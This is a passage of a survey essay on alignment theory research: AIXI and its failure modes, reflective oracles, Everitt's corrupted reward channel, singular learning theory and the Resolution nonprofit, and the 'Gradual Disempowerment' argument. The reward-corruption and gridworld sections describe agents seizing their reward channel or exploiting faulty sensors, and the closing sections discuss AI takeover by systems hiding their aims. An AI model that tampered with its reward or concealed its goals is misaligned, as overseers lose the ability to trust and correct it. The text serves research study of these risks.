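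Of these ideas, academics have taken up program equilibrium the most. Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell have applied it to the design of institutions, which also publish some of the rules they follow. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) includes the proof about two FairBots in an appendix. Academics have made less use of updateless decision theory, though *Anthropic Decision Theory*, a technical report from Oxford, presents its theory as a special version of updateless decision theory for reasoning about one's own existence. Most of the other work is still on LessWrong and the forums that grew out of it.

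The subject matter probably explains this better than geography does. "Which program should I submit?" is an ordinary game theory question that can be answered with theorems, and Oesterheld says that asking it avoids some of the philosophy. Asking "What should I do, given that I am a program?" raises Schwarz's objection again.

A few people have implemented program games, with humbling results. Two people who worked on the 2014 paper wrote software that checks which of their programs cooperate. But in a tournament that LessWrong users held at about the same time, many entries only searched the opponent's code for particular words. Oesterheld recalls that the winner contained the words these entries searched for and defected anyway. Filan later entered another tournament, which strictly limited the programs' length and running time, and found that crude text checks were still better than nothing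 for anyone who couldn't fit something smarter within the length limit.

Companies also have good reasons not to let competitors read their systems. Trading firms already run programs against each other and keep the code secret, because one firm's gain is usually another's loss. Oesterheld expects that AI systems will usually have only partial information about each other, and suggests experiments in which one language model is given another's prompt but can't use its weights.

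## What became of the theory of ideal agents from Lugano and Canberra?

Kosoy's agenda starts from a theory older than LessWrong. In 2000 Marcus Hutter, then at the AI institute IDSIA in Lugano, Switzerland, defined AIXI, an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Hutter later moved to the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra, where doctoral students worked out how such an agent could go wrong. Unlike Dai or Kosoy, this group published in academic venues from the start, and several of its members then took jobs at AI companies.

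### AIXI, term by term

AIXI acts in steps. At step *t* it takes an action *a*ₜ and receives a percept *e*ₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward *r*ₜ between 0 and 1. If it lives for *m* steps, it chooses

*a*ₜ = argmax(*a*ₜ) Σ(*e*ₜ) … max(*a*ₘ) Σ(*e*ₘ) [*r*ₜ + … + *r*ₘ] × Σ(*p*) 2^(−|*p*|).

The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

1. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs *p* that would output the percepts *e*₁ to *e*ₘ in response to the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₘ. Each program is a possible environment. A program of |*p*| bits has weight 2^(−|*p*|), so each extra bit halves it. A program that gets any past percept wrong drops out.
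2. The bracket is the total reward from now until the end.
3. The alternating Σ and max average over what the environment might do and take the best of what the agent might do, working back from the last step to the present.
4. The argmax picks the action that starts the best plan.

Weights like these are called a universal prior, because every computable environment gets a weight above zero. A program's length depends on its language, so AIXI's definition is incomplete until someone chooses a language (formally, a universal Turing machine).

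Suppose an agent can press a red or a blue button each round, and only two programs fit what it has seen.

| Program | Length | Weight | Share | Red pays | Blue pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3 bits | 1/8 | 80% | 0.6 | 0 |
| Generous | 5 bits | 1/32 | 20% | 0.6 | 1 |

With ten rounds left, pressing red every time earns 6 points. If the agent tries blue first, it has a 20% chance of finding that blue gives points and earning 10 in total. Otherwise it loses one round and goes back to red for 5.4. The average is 6.32, so AIXI tries blue. With fewer than six rounds left, it would stay with red. AIXI explores whenever it expects the information to gain it more points than exploring loses, so its designers don't have to add curiosity separately.

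### A bad choice of language

In a third program, red gives a reward of 0.6 each round, but pressing blue even once means zero reward for ever. This program would be long in most languages, so its weight would be tiny. But someone could pick a language in which it takes one bit while the other two keep their lengths. It then has 76% of the weight, and trying blue is worth about 1.5 points over ten rounds, against 6 for red, so AIXI presses red. All three programs predict the same reward for red, so the agent learns nothing from pressing it and never finds out whether pressing blue would really end all reward. Even with a very long life ahead, it would try blue only if red gave less than about 0.06 a round.

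Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that this can happen with any policy a computer can carry out. For every such policy there is a universal prior, which they call dogmatic, that makes AIXI follow the policy as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from doing so. In one of their examples, the agent predicts only every third bit of a string correctly, which is worse than guessing.

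Agents have this problem because they see only the results of what they do. A pure predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed, so a bad language adds only a fixed number of errors.

Leike and Hutter also built an "indifference" prior for an agent with a lifetime of *m* steps. In the programming language they chose, the first *m* bits of every program scramble the agent's actions. Every scrambling is equally likely, so every action has the same expected reward and AIXI might as well act at random. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a prior that stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on running time and program length, from acting at all.

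These results removed most of the reasons for calling AIXI optimal. Hutter and Shane Legg had proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average reward across all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure and the agent use the same language, but otherwise it can score close to the minimum, and an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum. Hutter had also proved that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that the same is true of every policy, because for any policy, some environment rewards it more than its rivals.

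The theorems show that bad priors exist, not that a sensible person would choose one. Leike and Hutter call the languages that produce such priors unnatural. But they report that the one serious attempt to define which languages are natural failed, and their argument applies to most Bayesian agents that learn by acting.

Extra exploration helps, but it can be unsafe. An agent called BayesExp eventually does well on average in every computable environment, but only by trying things that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this guarantee by falling into a trap, because every policy is optimal for an agent that can no longer affect anything.

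### Other agents in the world

None of AIXI's hypotheses contains a second AIXI. This is a case of the grain of truth problem, which much simpler learners also face. Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, and each believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round or until somebody defects, whichever comes first, and will defect from then on. The best response is a strategy of the same kind, so each player has allowed for what the other actually does. If they also allow for tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer among the strategies they consider possible.

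In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that Bayesian players in a repeated game end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain by switching strategy, if each player gives the others' true strategies some probability, however small. Until 2016, theorists knew only toy classes of strategies that met this condition.

The tool for a larger class came from Berkeley. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described it in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than *p*?", even about programs that consult the same oracle. It avoids contradictions because it may answer at random when the true probability is exactly *p*. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether the program itself outputs 1 more than half the time, then do the opposite of what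 the answer predicts. Either fixed answer would be false, but if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is the case where random answers are allowed.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, gave every program access to one such oracle. They showed that a Bayesian mixture of all these programs and the best policy for an agent whose beliefs are that mixture are both programs of the same kind. Each agent's hypotheses therefore include worlds that contain other agents as capable as itself. A computer can approximate the oracle by giving answers that eventually settle, though nobody can tell when they have.

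Earlier theorems had seemed to rule out such a class. They assume that for every randomising strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that only makes moves the randomising one has a real chance of making. This assumption is false for some strategies that use the oracle's random answers.

Dogmatic priors still cause trouble when the agents don't know which game they are playing. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Leike and colleagues describe priors that make the first player keep repeating heads, heads, tails while the second always shows heads. The second player wins only a third of the time but never tries anything else. Thompson sampling solves this problem. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts on it for a while, and then picks again. Agents that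 do this come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium in any computable game.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) write that the 2016 paper concentrated on Thompson sampling and did not fully or correctly state and prove an answer to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerns ordinary Bayesian players in a known game. The new paper gives that answer. Leike and Taylor co-wrote both papers, and the manuscript of the second is dated September 2024.

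Kosoy and Pathak still call the problem open, despite "some recent progress using reflective oracles". They want a natural class, and it is a lot to assume that rival agents all consult the same oracle, whose answers take all of them into account. So the dispute is over whether this assumption is acceptable, not whether the theorem is true.

### When the reward is wrong

The work described so far assumes that the agent's reward measures what its designers want. Tom Everitt, another of Hutter's students, dropped that assumption with several co-authors in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). The program that scores an agent may have a bug, a supervisor may be deceived, or the agent may take over the reward channel and give itself the maximum reward. The paper studies how an agent can learn to earn the true reward when its data may be corrupt.

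Suppose a robot earns a true reward of 0.5 in every room it cleans, and a faulty sensor in the laundry reports 1 when the robot sits there doing nothing. The robot will settle in the laundry. More visits won't correct the error, as they would if it were random noise, because the sensor reports 1 every time. A cleverer learner would do no better with the same data, because it would get exactly the same readings in a world where sitting in the laundry really is worth 1.

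In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns what the laundry is worth only by being there, through the faulty sensor. The solution is to let it learn about the laundry from elsewhere as well, so that it can notice when the evidence conflicts. Everitt and his co-authors compared several methods on this basis. They judged the safest to be learning values from stories and semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent gets only some of its feedback from the usual reward.

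### What went with them to the companies

Legg, who had been Hutter's student in Lugano, co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Leike and Everitt joined the company after leaving Canberra. Leike moved to OpenAI in 2021 and to Anthropic in 2024. Hutter now divides his time between DeepMind and ANU.

They clearly took their worry about faulty rewards with them. Leike, Everitt and Legg, with others, wrote *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test environments for ordinary learning agents. One environment turns the corrupted reward problem into a test that anyone can run. The agent should water tomatoes, but if it steps on a certain square, every tomato looks watered and it collects the full reward. The same year, Leike and Legg worked with Christiano and others on *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which describes how to train an agent on people's judgements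 of which of two short clips shows better behaviour. Companies later made this kind of training a standard step in producing chatbots.

Counting that as the fourth grade of uptake for the Canberra theory would be too generous, because the method uses no universal prior and no oracle, and Christiano had reached the idea of learning from human judgements by another route. The method and the theory share the question of how an agent should learn its goal when nobody can write down a reliable reward. The companies don't seem to have adopted universal priors, at least in their published safety work.

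Leike wrote about ideal agents in Canberra, and most of his later papers are about trained networks. The timing suggests that moving to a hub changed the direction of his work, though researchers everywhere were taking up deep learning in those years. Hutter joined the same company and kept proving theorems about AIXI, so the move didn't require a change of subject.

### Agents that belong to the world they predict

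New people have recently started working on the theory, some of them at Google. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, 2025) extends it to agents that treat themselves as part of the world. AIXI's hypotheses describe only how the world responds to its actions. In the new theory, each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the program that produces the agent's own actions, so the agent has to predict what it will do as well as what it will see.

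An agent's own choice can be evidence about what others will choose. In Oesterheld's version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with a copy earns the agent $2 more than defecting, while defecting against an unrelated player earns it $1 more. The agent should therefore cooperate if it thinks the chance that the other player is its copy is more than one in three.

A preference for short programs makes copies more plausible. A universe with two copies of a 20-bit program takes little more than 20 bits to describe, while one with two unrelated 20-bit programs takes about 40. The universe with copies therefore gets roughly a million times the weight of any one universe with unrelated programs. But there may be up to a million of those, so the agent doesn't start out sure that it faces a copy. Meulemans and colleagues prove that every universal prior of this type links an agent's beliefs about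 itself to its beliefs about its surroundings.

They also offer a way to avoid Schwarz's complaint that functional decision theory has to suppose a mathematical falsehood. Their agent doesn't know which program it is running. When it considers an action, it narrows its beliefs to the universes in which it takes that action. It has ruled none of these out in advance, so it doesn't have to suppose anything mathematically false. Reasoning this way makes the agent an evidential decision theorist, so a causal theorist like Schwarz would still object to its choices.

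In 2023 Hutter and several colleagues described Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future behaviour and picks the best next action given that prediction, instead of planning far ahead. To show that it ends up acting as well as AIXI, they needed a certain condition to hold. They conjectured that it would for reasonable sets of hypotheses, exotic cases aside. Meulemans and colleagues disproved the conjecture using a dogmatic prior of the kind Leike and Hutter had described. They credit Cole Wyeth, of the University of Waterloo in Canada, with pointing out the failure at about the same time on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong.

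Wyeth has become the main new contributor from outside the companies. Wyeth and colleagues showed that reflective oracles give Self-AIXI consistent beliefs about its own policy, a property the 2023 paper had assumed without proof. Wyeth and Hutter also studied an agent that has no oracle and predicts its actions and percepts with a single mixture. They found sequences from which it fails to learn.

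Their *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) addresses the programs in AIXI's mixture that stop producing percepts after a while. Theorists often interpret this as a chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating it as complete ignorance of what comes next, and valuing it with imprecise probability. Starting from AIXI, they arrive close to Kosoy's credal sets.

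Judged by uptake, this work counts as an extension of the theory. Hutter co-wrote the papers, so some of the progress is the founder's own, but most of the Google group came from elsewhere. They aim to improve learning among many agents rather than alignment, and they leave open how an agent could rewrite itself and still keep its earlier goals.

### What can an uncomputable ideal show about a trained network?

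No computer can run AIXI or its embedded successor. These agents update exactly on one continuous history, whereas engineers train neural networks by adjusting their parameters a little at a time on batches of separate examples. This difference gives reason to doubt that theorems about the agents apply to neural networks.

Meulemans and colleagues reply that language models resemble their ideal agents more closely than it appears. A language model acting as an agent also predicts one stream of text containing both its own actions and its observations. A network trained on records of agents that predict one another returns a prediction without endlessly simulating them, much as their ideal predictor does. But they concede that any practical version will probably lack the grain of truth their guarantees depend on, and that nobody knows whether performance would then decline gradually or collapse.

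That is a serious gap for the positive results, but less so for the negative ones. If an agent with unlimited computing power can stay stuck because of its initial beliefs, then more computing power alone can't fix this, although the theorem doesn't show how often a real network would start with beliefs that bad. The corrupted reward problem hardly depends on the agent being ideal, because it arises for any learner whose only evidence about its goal is a signal that can go wrong. It was the problem the Canberra theorists kept working on after they left.

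## How did singular learning theory reach Berkeley from Tokyo and Melbourne?

Dai, Kosoy and Hutter began with idealised agents, so it is unclear how far their theorems apply to trained neural networks. Singular learning theory is about the networks themselves. Sumio Watanabe, a mathematician in Tokyo, developed it as a theory of Bayesian learning and gave the standard account in 2009. Daniel Murfet, a pure mathematician in Melbourne, later built an alignment programme on it with several collaborators. They measured language models with billions of parameters, and in 2026 they joined British government researchers in a new organisation based in Berkeley.

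### Counting good parameter settings

Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly the network fits the data. Classical statistics assumes a single best setting of the parameters, with the loss rising in every direction around it like the sides of a bowl. This assumption fails for neural networks because different settings can compute exactly the same function. In a simple example from Levine's *Math for AI safety* (2026), one column of a weight matrix contains only zeros, so the matching row of the matrix before it can take any values without changing the output. The best settings then form a curve or a surface instead of a point, and statisticians call the model singular.

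Watanabe's central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ, which measures how quickly low-loss parameter settings become scarce as the loss threshold tightens. The volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε approaches zero.

If a model has a single parameter *w* and its loss is *w*², the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum lie between −√ε and √ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is *w*⁴, they lie between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4.

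| Loss | λ | Width at ε = 0.0001 | Width at ε = 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w*² | 1/2 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| *w*⁴ | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

At the first tolerance the flatter minimum has ten times the volume, and at the second a hundred times.

If the loss rises quadratically in every direction, each parameter adds 1/2 to λ, so a model with *d* parameters has λ = *d*/2. A direction along which the loss rises only like *w*⁴ adds 1/4, and one along which the loss doesn't change adds nothing. For example, if the loss is (*u* + *v*)², only the sum of the two parameters matters, so λ is 1/2 instead of 1.

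### Which solution a Bayesian learner prefers

A Bayesian learner gives each setting a weight that depends on how well it predicts the data. The total weight of a region around a minimum therefore depends on how well its settings fit and on how many of them there are. The region's free energy is minus the logarithm of that total, so the region with the lowest free energy has the most weight. Watanabe showed that for a large number of examples *n*, it is approximately

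*F* = *nL* + λ log *n*,

where *L* is the average loss at the minimum. The second term comes from the volume. A setting whose average loss is 1/*n* above the minimum has only 37% of the best setting's weight, so the settings that count are those within about 1/*n*. Their volume is roughly *n*^(−λ), and minus the logarithm of that is λ log *n*. (The full formula has a smaller correction for some kinds of singularity.)

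If the two minima in the table have equal loss, a learner with 10,000 examples gives the flatter one about ten times the weight. Until there is enough data, a flatter solution can outweigh one that fits better. Suppose solution A has an average loss of 0.10 and a λ of 50, while B has a loss of 0.11 and a λ of 20. With 10,000 examples, A's free energy is about 1,461 and B's is 1,284, so B gets more weight. With 100,000 examples, the free energies are about 10,576 and 11,230, so A gets more. The switch comes at about 31,000 examples and is abrupt, because even a small gap in free energy means a large ratio of weights.

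λ also determines how well the learner predicts new data. Its expected error, beyond what is unavoidable, is about λ/*n*. This is why a network with a huge number of parameters can still generalise if most of them hardly matter. But the theorem, as Levine presents it, assumes that the model can represent the truth exactly. That is realizability, the assumption that Kosoy's group has been trying to do without.

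### From Melbourne to Timaeus

Singular learning theory is relevant to alignment because two networks can fit the same training data in different ways and then behave differently elsewhere. In an experiment that Levine describes, researchers trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right instead of learning to find the coin, and nobody could have noticed until the coin moved. If researchers can tell from the geometry of the loss which solution a network has found, or when it changes from one to another, they could learn things that tests resembling the training data miss.

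Murfet gave up a tenured post to work on this, and founded Timaeus in 2023 with Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and others. In its founding announcement, Timaeus described itself as remote-first, with most collaboration through online seminars and a chat server, and regular meetings at workshops and conferences. Its researchers work on developmental interpretability, in which they try to understand a network by following how its internal structure forms during training. In May 2024, episode 31 of AXRP featured a long interview with Murfet, which included how the theory had "hit AI alignment".

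Nobody can compute λ exactly for a large network, so the theory alone would have been of limited use to the programme. The exact method uses resolution of singularities, a technique from algebraic geometry, and is practical only for small models. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (March 2026) was still deriving upper bounds on λ for three-layer networks.

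Edmund Lau, Murfet and colleagues instead found a way to estimate the local learning coefficient, which is λ for the neighbourhood of one trained network. It has three steps:

1. Start from the trained parameters and keep changing them by gradient descent with added random noise, while a pull towards the starting point stops them from wandering off.
2. Record the loss at each setting visited, and average how far it is above the starting loss.
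3. Multiply that average by a number *t*, which also controls how strongly the process favours settings with low loss.

The one-parameter examples show why this works. If we ignore the pull, the process visits each setting in proportion to *e*^(−*t* × loss). The average loss is then 1/(2*t*) for *w*² and 1/(4*t*) for *w*⁴. Multiplying by *t* gives 1/2 and 1/4, the correct values of λ.

### What the measurements found

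The first notable results came from small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Transformers gradually learn to use information from earlier in a text, an ability called in-context learning. In a post about a 2024 paper by Hoogland, Murfet and colleagues, Carroll reports that this ability develops in distinct stages, and that researchers can detect the stages from the geometry of the loss without specifying in advance what to look for. The stages look like the abrupt switches in the free energy example, but those switches depend on how much data a Bayesian has seen, not on how long a network has been trained.

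Nobody knows the true λ of a large model, so the estimates can't be checked against it directly. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) looked for an independent check. If a model uses few of its parameters' possible distinctions, storing those parameters less precisely shouldn't do much harm. They first proved a version of this idea, that the extra message length needed to send data using a suitably coded model grows like λ log *n*. Then they compressed Pythia models, a family of open language models, at many points in training, using versions with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Models with higher estimates were harder to compress. When they compressed the models by rounding the parameters, the relationship was close to linear over much of training. This is good evidence that the estimates track something real, though it doesn't show that they equal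 λ.

By 2026 the group was trying to change models as well as measure them. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) proposed working backwards from a desired change in a model to the training data that would produce it, and tried this on small transformers and artificial tasks. That September, in *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the method to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. Reward models score responses, and developers use the scores to train chatbots. Many reward models give higher scores to long or elaborately formatted answers, even wrong ones.

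They first trained a reward model on 74,508 pairs of responses, then sampled parameter settings near the result. For each pair, they checked whether the settings that fitted it better also did better on a hard test, in which the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the right one. They then retrained the model, giving more weight to pairs for which this was true and less to pairs whose better-fitting settings did better on an easy test, in which style points to the right answer.

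| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: style favours the right answer | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Normal: both answers have the same style | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Hard: style favours the wrong answer | 42.4% | 56.6% |

Average accuracy hardly changed, but the model relied less on style. The method also lowered accuracy on the easy test by 44 points when a question deserved a real answer and the alternative was a refusal. The team traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. When they reset the weights of those pairs, the drop shrank to 13 points.

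The largest model so far has 27 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues reused the weights they had calculated for the smaller model instead of measuring this one, and its accuracy on the hard test rose by 13.6 points. A model from a different family gained only 2.8 points. The calculation took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, while a rival method that needs no training has gained up to 13.2 points. Wang and colleagues also pushed the weights well beyond the small changes for which their formula holds. They describe the success of this as an empirical finding that the theory did not predict.

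The theory has reached the third grade of uptake, implementation, on models people use, and outsiders have begun testing it. None of this amounts to the highest grade, in which a company uses the theory to train a model it deploys.

### An outside test

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026), from the University of California, Los Angeles, examines whether the geometry agrees with a more direct way of finding out what a network's parts do, which is to disable them and see what changes. The researchers used a billion-parameter Pythia model and a task with a known solution, closing nested brackets in the right order. By disabling components, they identified 26 of the model's 144 as the ones that perform the task.

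At the end of training, ranking all 144 components by estimated learning coefficient gave a fairly similar order to ranking them by how much disabling each one mattered (correlation 0.64). On brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16. Over the course of training, a simpler measure of curvature rose and fell with the components' importance, but mostly because of a trend across the whole model.

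Ji and colleagues also found two problems with the usual practice. Under the standard settings, the random process moves each weight by several times its typical size, which changes the model's predictions and means the process is no longer exploring the neighbourhood of the trained network. A pull strong enough to prevent this almost entirely determines the samples. When they used a different method that stayed close enough, ordinary curvature, which statisticians could measure long before Watanabe, accounted for almost all of the estimates. At one typical setting, everything else contributed about 0.03% of the total. This result covers one model and one artificial task, but it suggests that the more exotic singularities in Watanabe's theory may add little in practice.

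### Does the theory explain anything that matters for alignment?

Joar Skalse, one of the four researchers who studied reinforcement learners in Newcomb's problem, attended a workshop on the theory in June 2023 and was not convinced. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, posted that November, Skalse argues that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise. One of Skalse's examples is a learner with 15 parameters that can only produce polynomials of degree four or less.

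Such a polynomial has five coefficients, so λ is 5/2 around a typical one, rather than the 15/2 expected from the number of parameters. The theory therefore explains why the ten spare parameters do no harm, but it gives no reason to expect the data to follow a polynomial. Similarly, it can explain why a network favours some functions over others, but not why those functions suit language or images so well.

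One reader replied that many settings of the 15 parameters give the zero function and many others give a different function, and that you have to calculate λ to know which function the theory counts as simpler. Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, thought the post should have begun by explaining the gap between what people want from a theory of deep learning and what this one currently provides. Foré also pointed out that Skalse's preferred alternative is itself a study of how singular models learn. Skalse's main point still holds after these replies, but it counts less against Murfet's programme than against some of the grander claims made for the theory, because a measurement can be useful to people who can't explain the phenomenon.

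Dmitry Vaintrob's objection threatens the measurements more. Watanabe's formula becomes exact as the amount of data approaches infinity, but Vaintrob argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that its error could be enormous for a large network with a realistic amount of data. The formula also depends on the singularities being exact.

A loss of *w*⁴ + 0.01*w*² shows the difficulty. Very close to the minimum, the second term is larger, so λ is 1/2. But when the loss is well above 0.0001, the first term is larger and λ appears to be 1/4. A learner with far fewer than 10,000 examples would behave as if λ were 1/4, so predictions based on the exact value would be misleading. Ji and colleagues found something similar in a real network, where their estimates kept rising as they tightened the tolerance, without settling on one number. Estimates made at the same tolerance can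 still be usefully compared, as the compression results suggest, but it is doubtful that they measure Watanabe's λ.

Engineers train networks with gradient descent, and Levine lists closing the gap between it and Bayesian learning as an open problem. Other theorists, however, have derived gradient descent as an approximation to a Bayesian rule.

Even if the theory passed all these tests, a low λ would not mean that a network is aligned. "Go right" may well be a simpler solution than "find the coin", so a learner biased towards simple solutions could learn the wrong one. Murfet and his colleagues accept that developers might use the theory to decide when and where to intervene in training, but would need something else to decide what behaviour to aim for. This was one of their reasons for joining another group.

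### Resolution

In June 2026, *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported that researchers from Timaeus and the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had launched a nonprofit called Sequent. After two weeks it changed its name to Resolution, because a startup also called Sequent had launched a month earlier. Irving explains in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that the new name refers partly to the technique for computing λ exactly.

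Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, was AISI's chief scientist and had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. The other founders include Murfet, Hoogland and van Wingerden from Timaeus, and Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from AISI. Resolution said at its launch that it planned a large office in Berkeley, with some researchers working remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere. It expected to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and wanted to raise $100–150 million.

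Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The funder confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. By August the organisation had merged with Timaeus and had nearly 30 staff, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. Kosoy's group, by comparison, had spent about $400,000 in a year.

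The founders argue for one large organisation mainly because its people would talk more often. If superintelligence arrives in a few years, separate groups that exchange ideas every six months will do so very few times, while talented people in the same building can do so every day. Their main example is their own collaboration. AISI's team worked on scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on tasks too hard for a person to judge unaided, for instance by having two systems debate. A theorist might prove that the debate has a safe equilibrium, but the proof is useless if training never reaches that equilibrium, and learning theory might show whether it does. The founders also argue that small theory groups have not yet changed how companies train their most advanced models, and that a large group could better afford the security needed for access to those models.

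These arguments for sharing a building would apply equally well in Melbourne. Irving had a more personal reason for choosing the Bay Area, writing in *Reflections on AISI* of leaving London to move back there "for family reasons".

The founders also explain why they didn't join an AI company, which would have solved the problem of access to models. One reason is that "We might need to yell". If they find only obstacles to alignment, they can say so more loudly from outside. The other is that they think safety research inside the companies has narrowed to a few mostly experimental approaches, and that newcomers get drawn into urgent work on current models. Irving left DeepMind in 2023 thinking that most of the safety work worth doing fitted better inside an AI developer, but now calls that "a bad take" and blames the narrow range of approaches inside the companies partly on groupthink. The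 founders admit that their own organisation could develop the same habits, and they plan to give each research director a lot of independence.

The order of events makes it hard to credit Berkeley with the theory's rise. Timaeus planned to work mostly online, and it had found stages in small transformers and measured models with 6.9 billion parameters before Resolution existed. Only the reward model paper carries Resolution's name. Lau was already at AISI when the compression paper came out in October 2025, so the two teams were collaborating well before they shared an office. The estimator probably did more to spread the theory than any relocation. It let other researchers test the theory on their own models without first learning algebraic geometry, whereas readers of Kosoy's posts had nothing to run for almost six years.

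Resolution may make it harder for someone to repeat that path. It does not plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, and its founders worry that recruiting experienced researchers will leave fewer to help beginners elsewhere. But it has made room for work without measurements by taking on an agent foundations team of five, including Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen lists infra-Bayesianism, updateless decision theory and reflective oracles as part of the tradition the team wants to continue. Gillen also expects most AI safety work, including the team's own, to be of little use if superintelligence comes soon, and thinks delaying superintelligence generally matters more.

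## What have small groups in Prague, Potsdam and Eindhoven contributed?

Resolution's founders want dozens of theorists in one organisation, but alignment theory in Prague and Potsdam has come from small groups, and in Eindhoven from one independent researcher. The best-known contribution is an argument, rather than a theorem, from the Alignment of Complex Systems (ACS) group at Charles University in Prague about how people could lose control of their future even if no AI ever tried to seize it.

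### Losing influence without a takeover

Many accounts of an AI catastrophe involve a sudden takeover by systems that had hidden their aims. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower route, and apply the word "alignment" to whole societies as well as to AI systems. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
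2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may collect those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, since money can buy political influence and political power can make money.
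6. If all of them drift together, people may end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

Most of the argument depends on the second step. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour. Businesses serve ordinary people because those people have money, which most of them earn by working. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues plot, wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete, so rising wages would be poor evidence that nothing is wrong.

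States also need people, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs police, who might refuse an order. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, Jan Kulveit compares a state run mostly by AI to today's oil states, which tend to be authoritarian because they don't rely on most of their citizens for taxes. Culture has a similar safeguard, since an ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, but one that AI systems create and spread could survive without human followers.

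Using one system to protect people from another can make them dependent on the system that protects them. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but it would then have leverage over its citizens because they would rely on it for money, and it would no longer rely on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people would depend on the state staying aligned with them while AI weakened its reasons to do so.

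"Gradual Disempowerment" suggests measuring AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and building AI delegates that represent people's interests. It predicts that limits on AI will mostly be stopgaps, because countries that give up AI's economic benefits could fall behind those that don't. It also says that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping humans from gradually losing influence to AI.

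### Does the argument need misaligned AI?

A detailed critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding all the power. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and if AIs do earn wages, governments can tax them. The few dozen people running the leading states and companies could ask truthful AI advisers what was about to happen to them, and would be few enough to agree on a way out. The critic guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

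Kulveit and colleagues had partly anticipated the point about capital. They cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Since those entrepreneurs were also human, the example shows that owners can lose their position but not that humans as a whole can.

The reply about coordination is stronger. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors argues that even if everybody had a fully aligned AI representative, collective action problems might remain unsolved. Suppose several small states are in an arms race, each with a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate a settlement, or they might race to be the first to make an irrevocable commitment. The author is unsure which, and says it depends on whether such problems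 get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together.

The critic's economic argument is persuasive for people who own a lot of capital, but most people don't. For them, rule by a few human owners could look much like the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear. The critic also accepts that the mechanism differs from a coup, since elites could end up with all the power just by letting markets and competition run.

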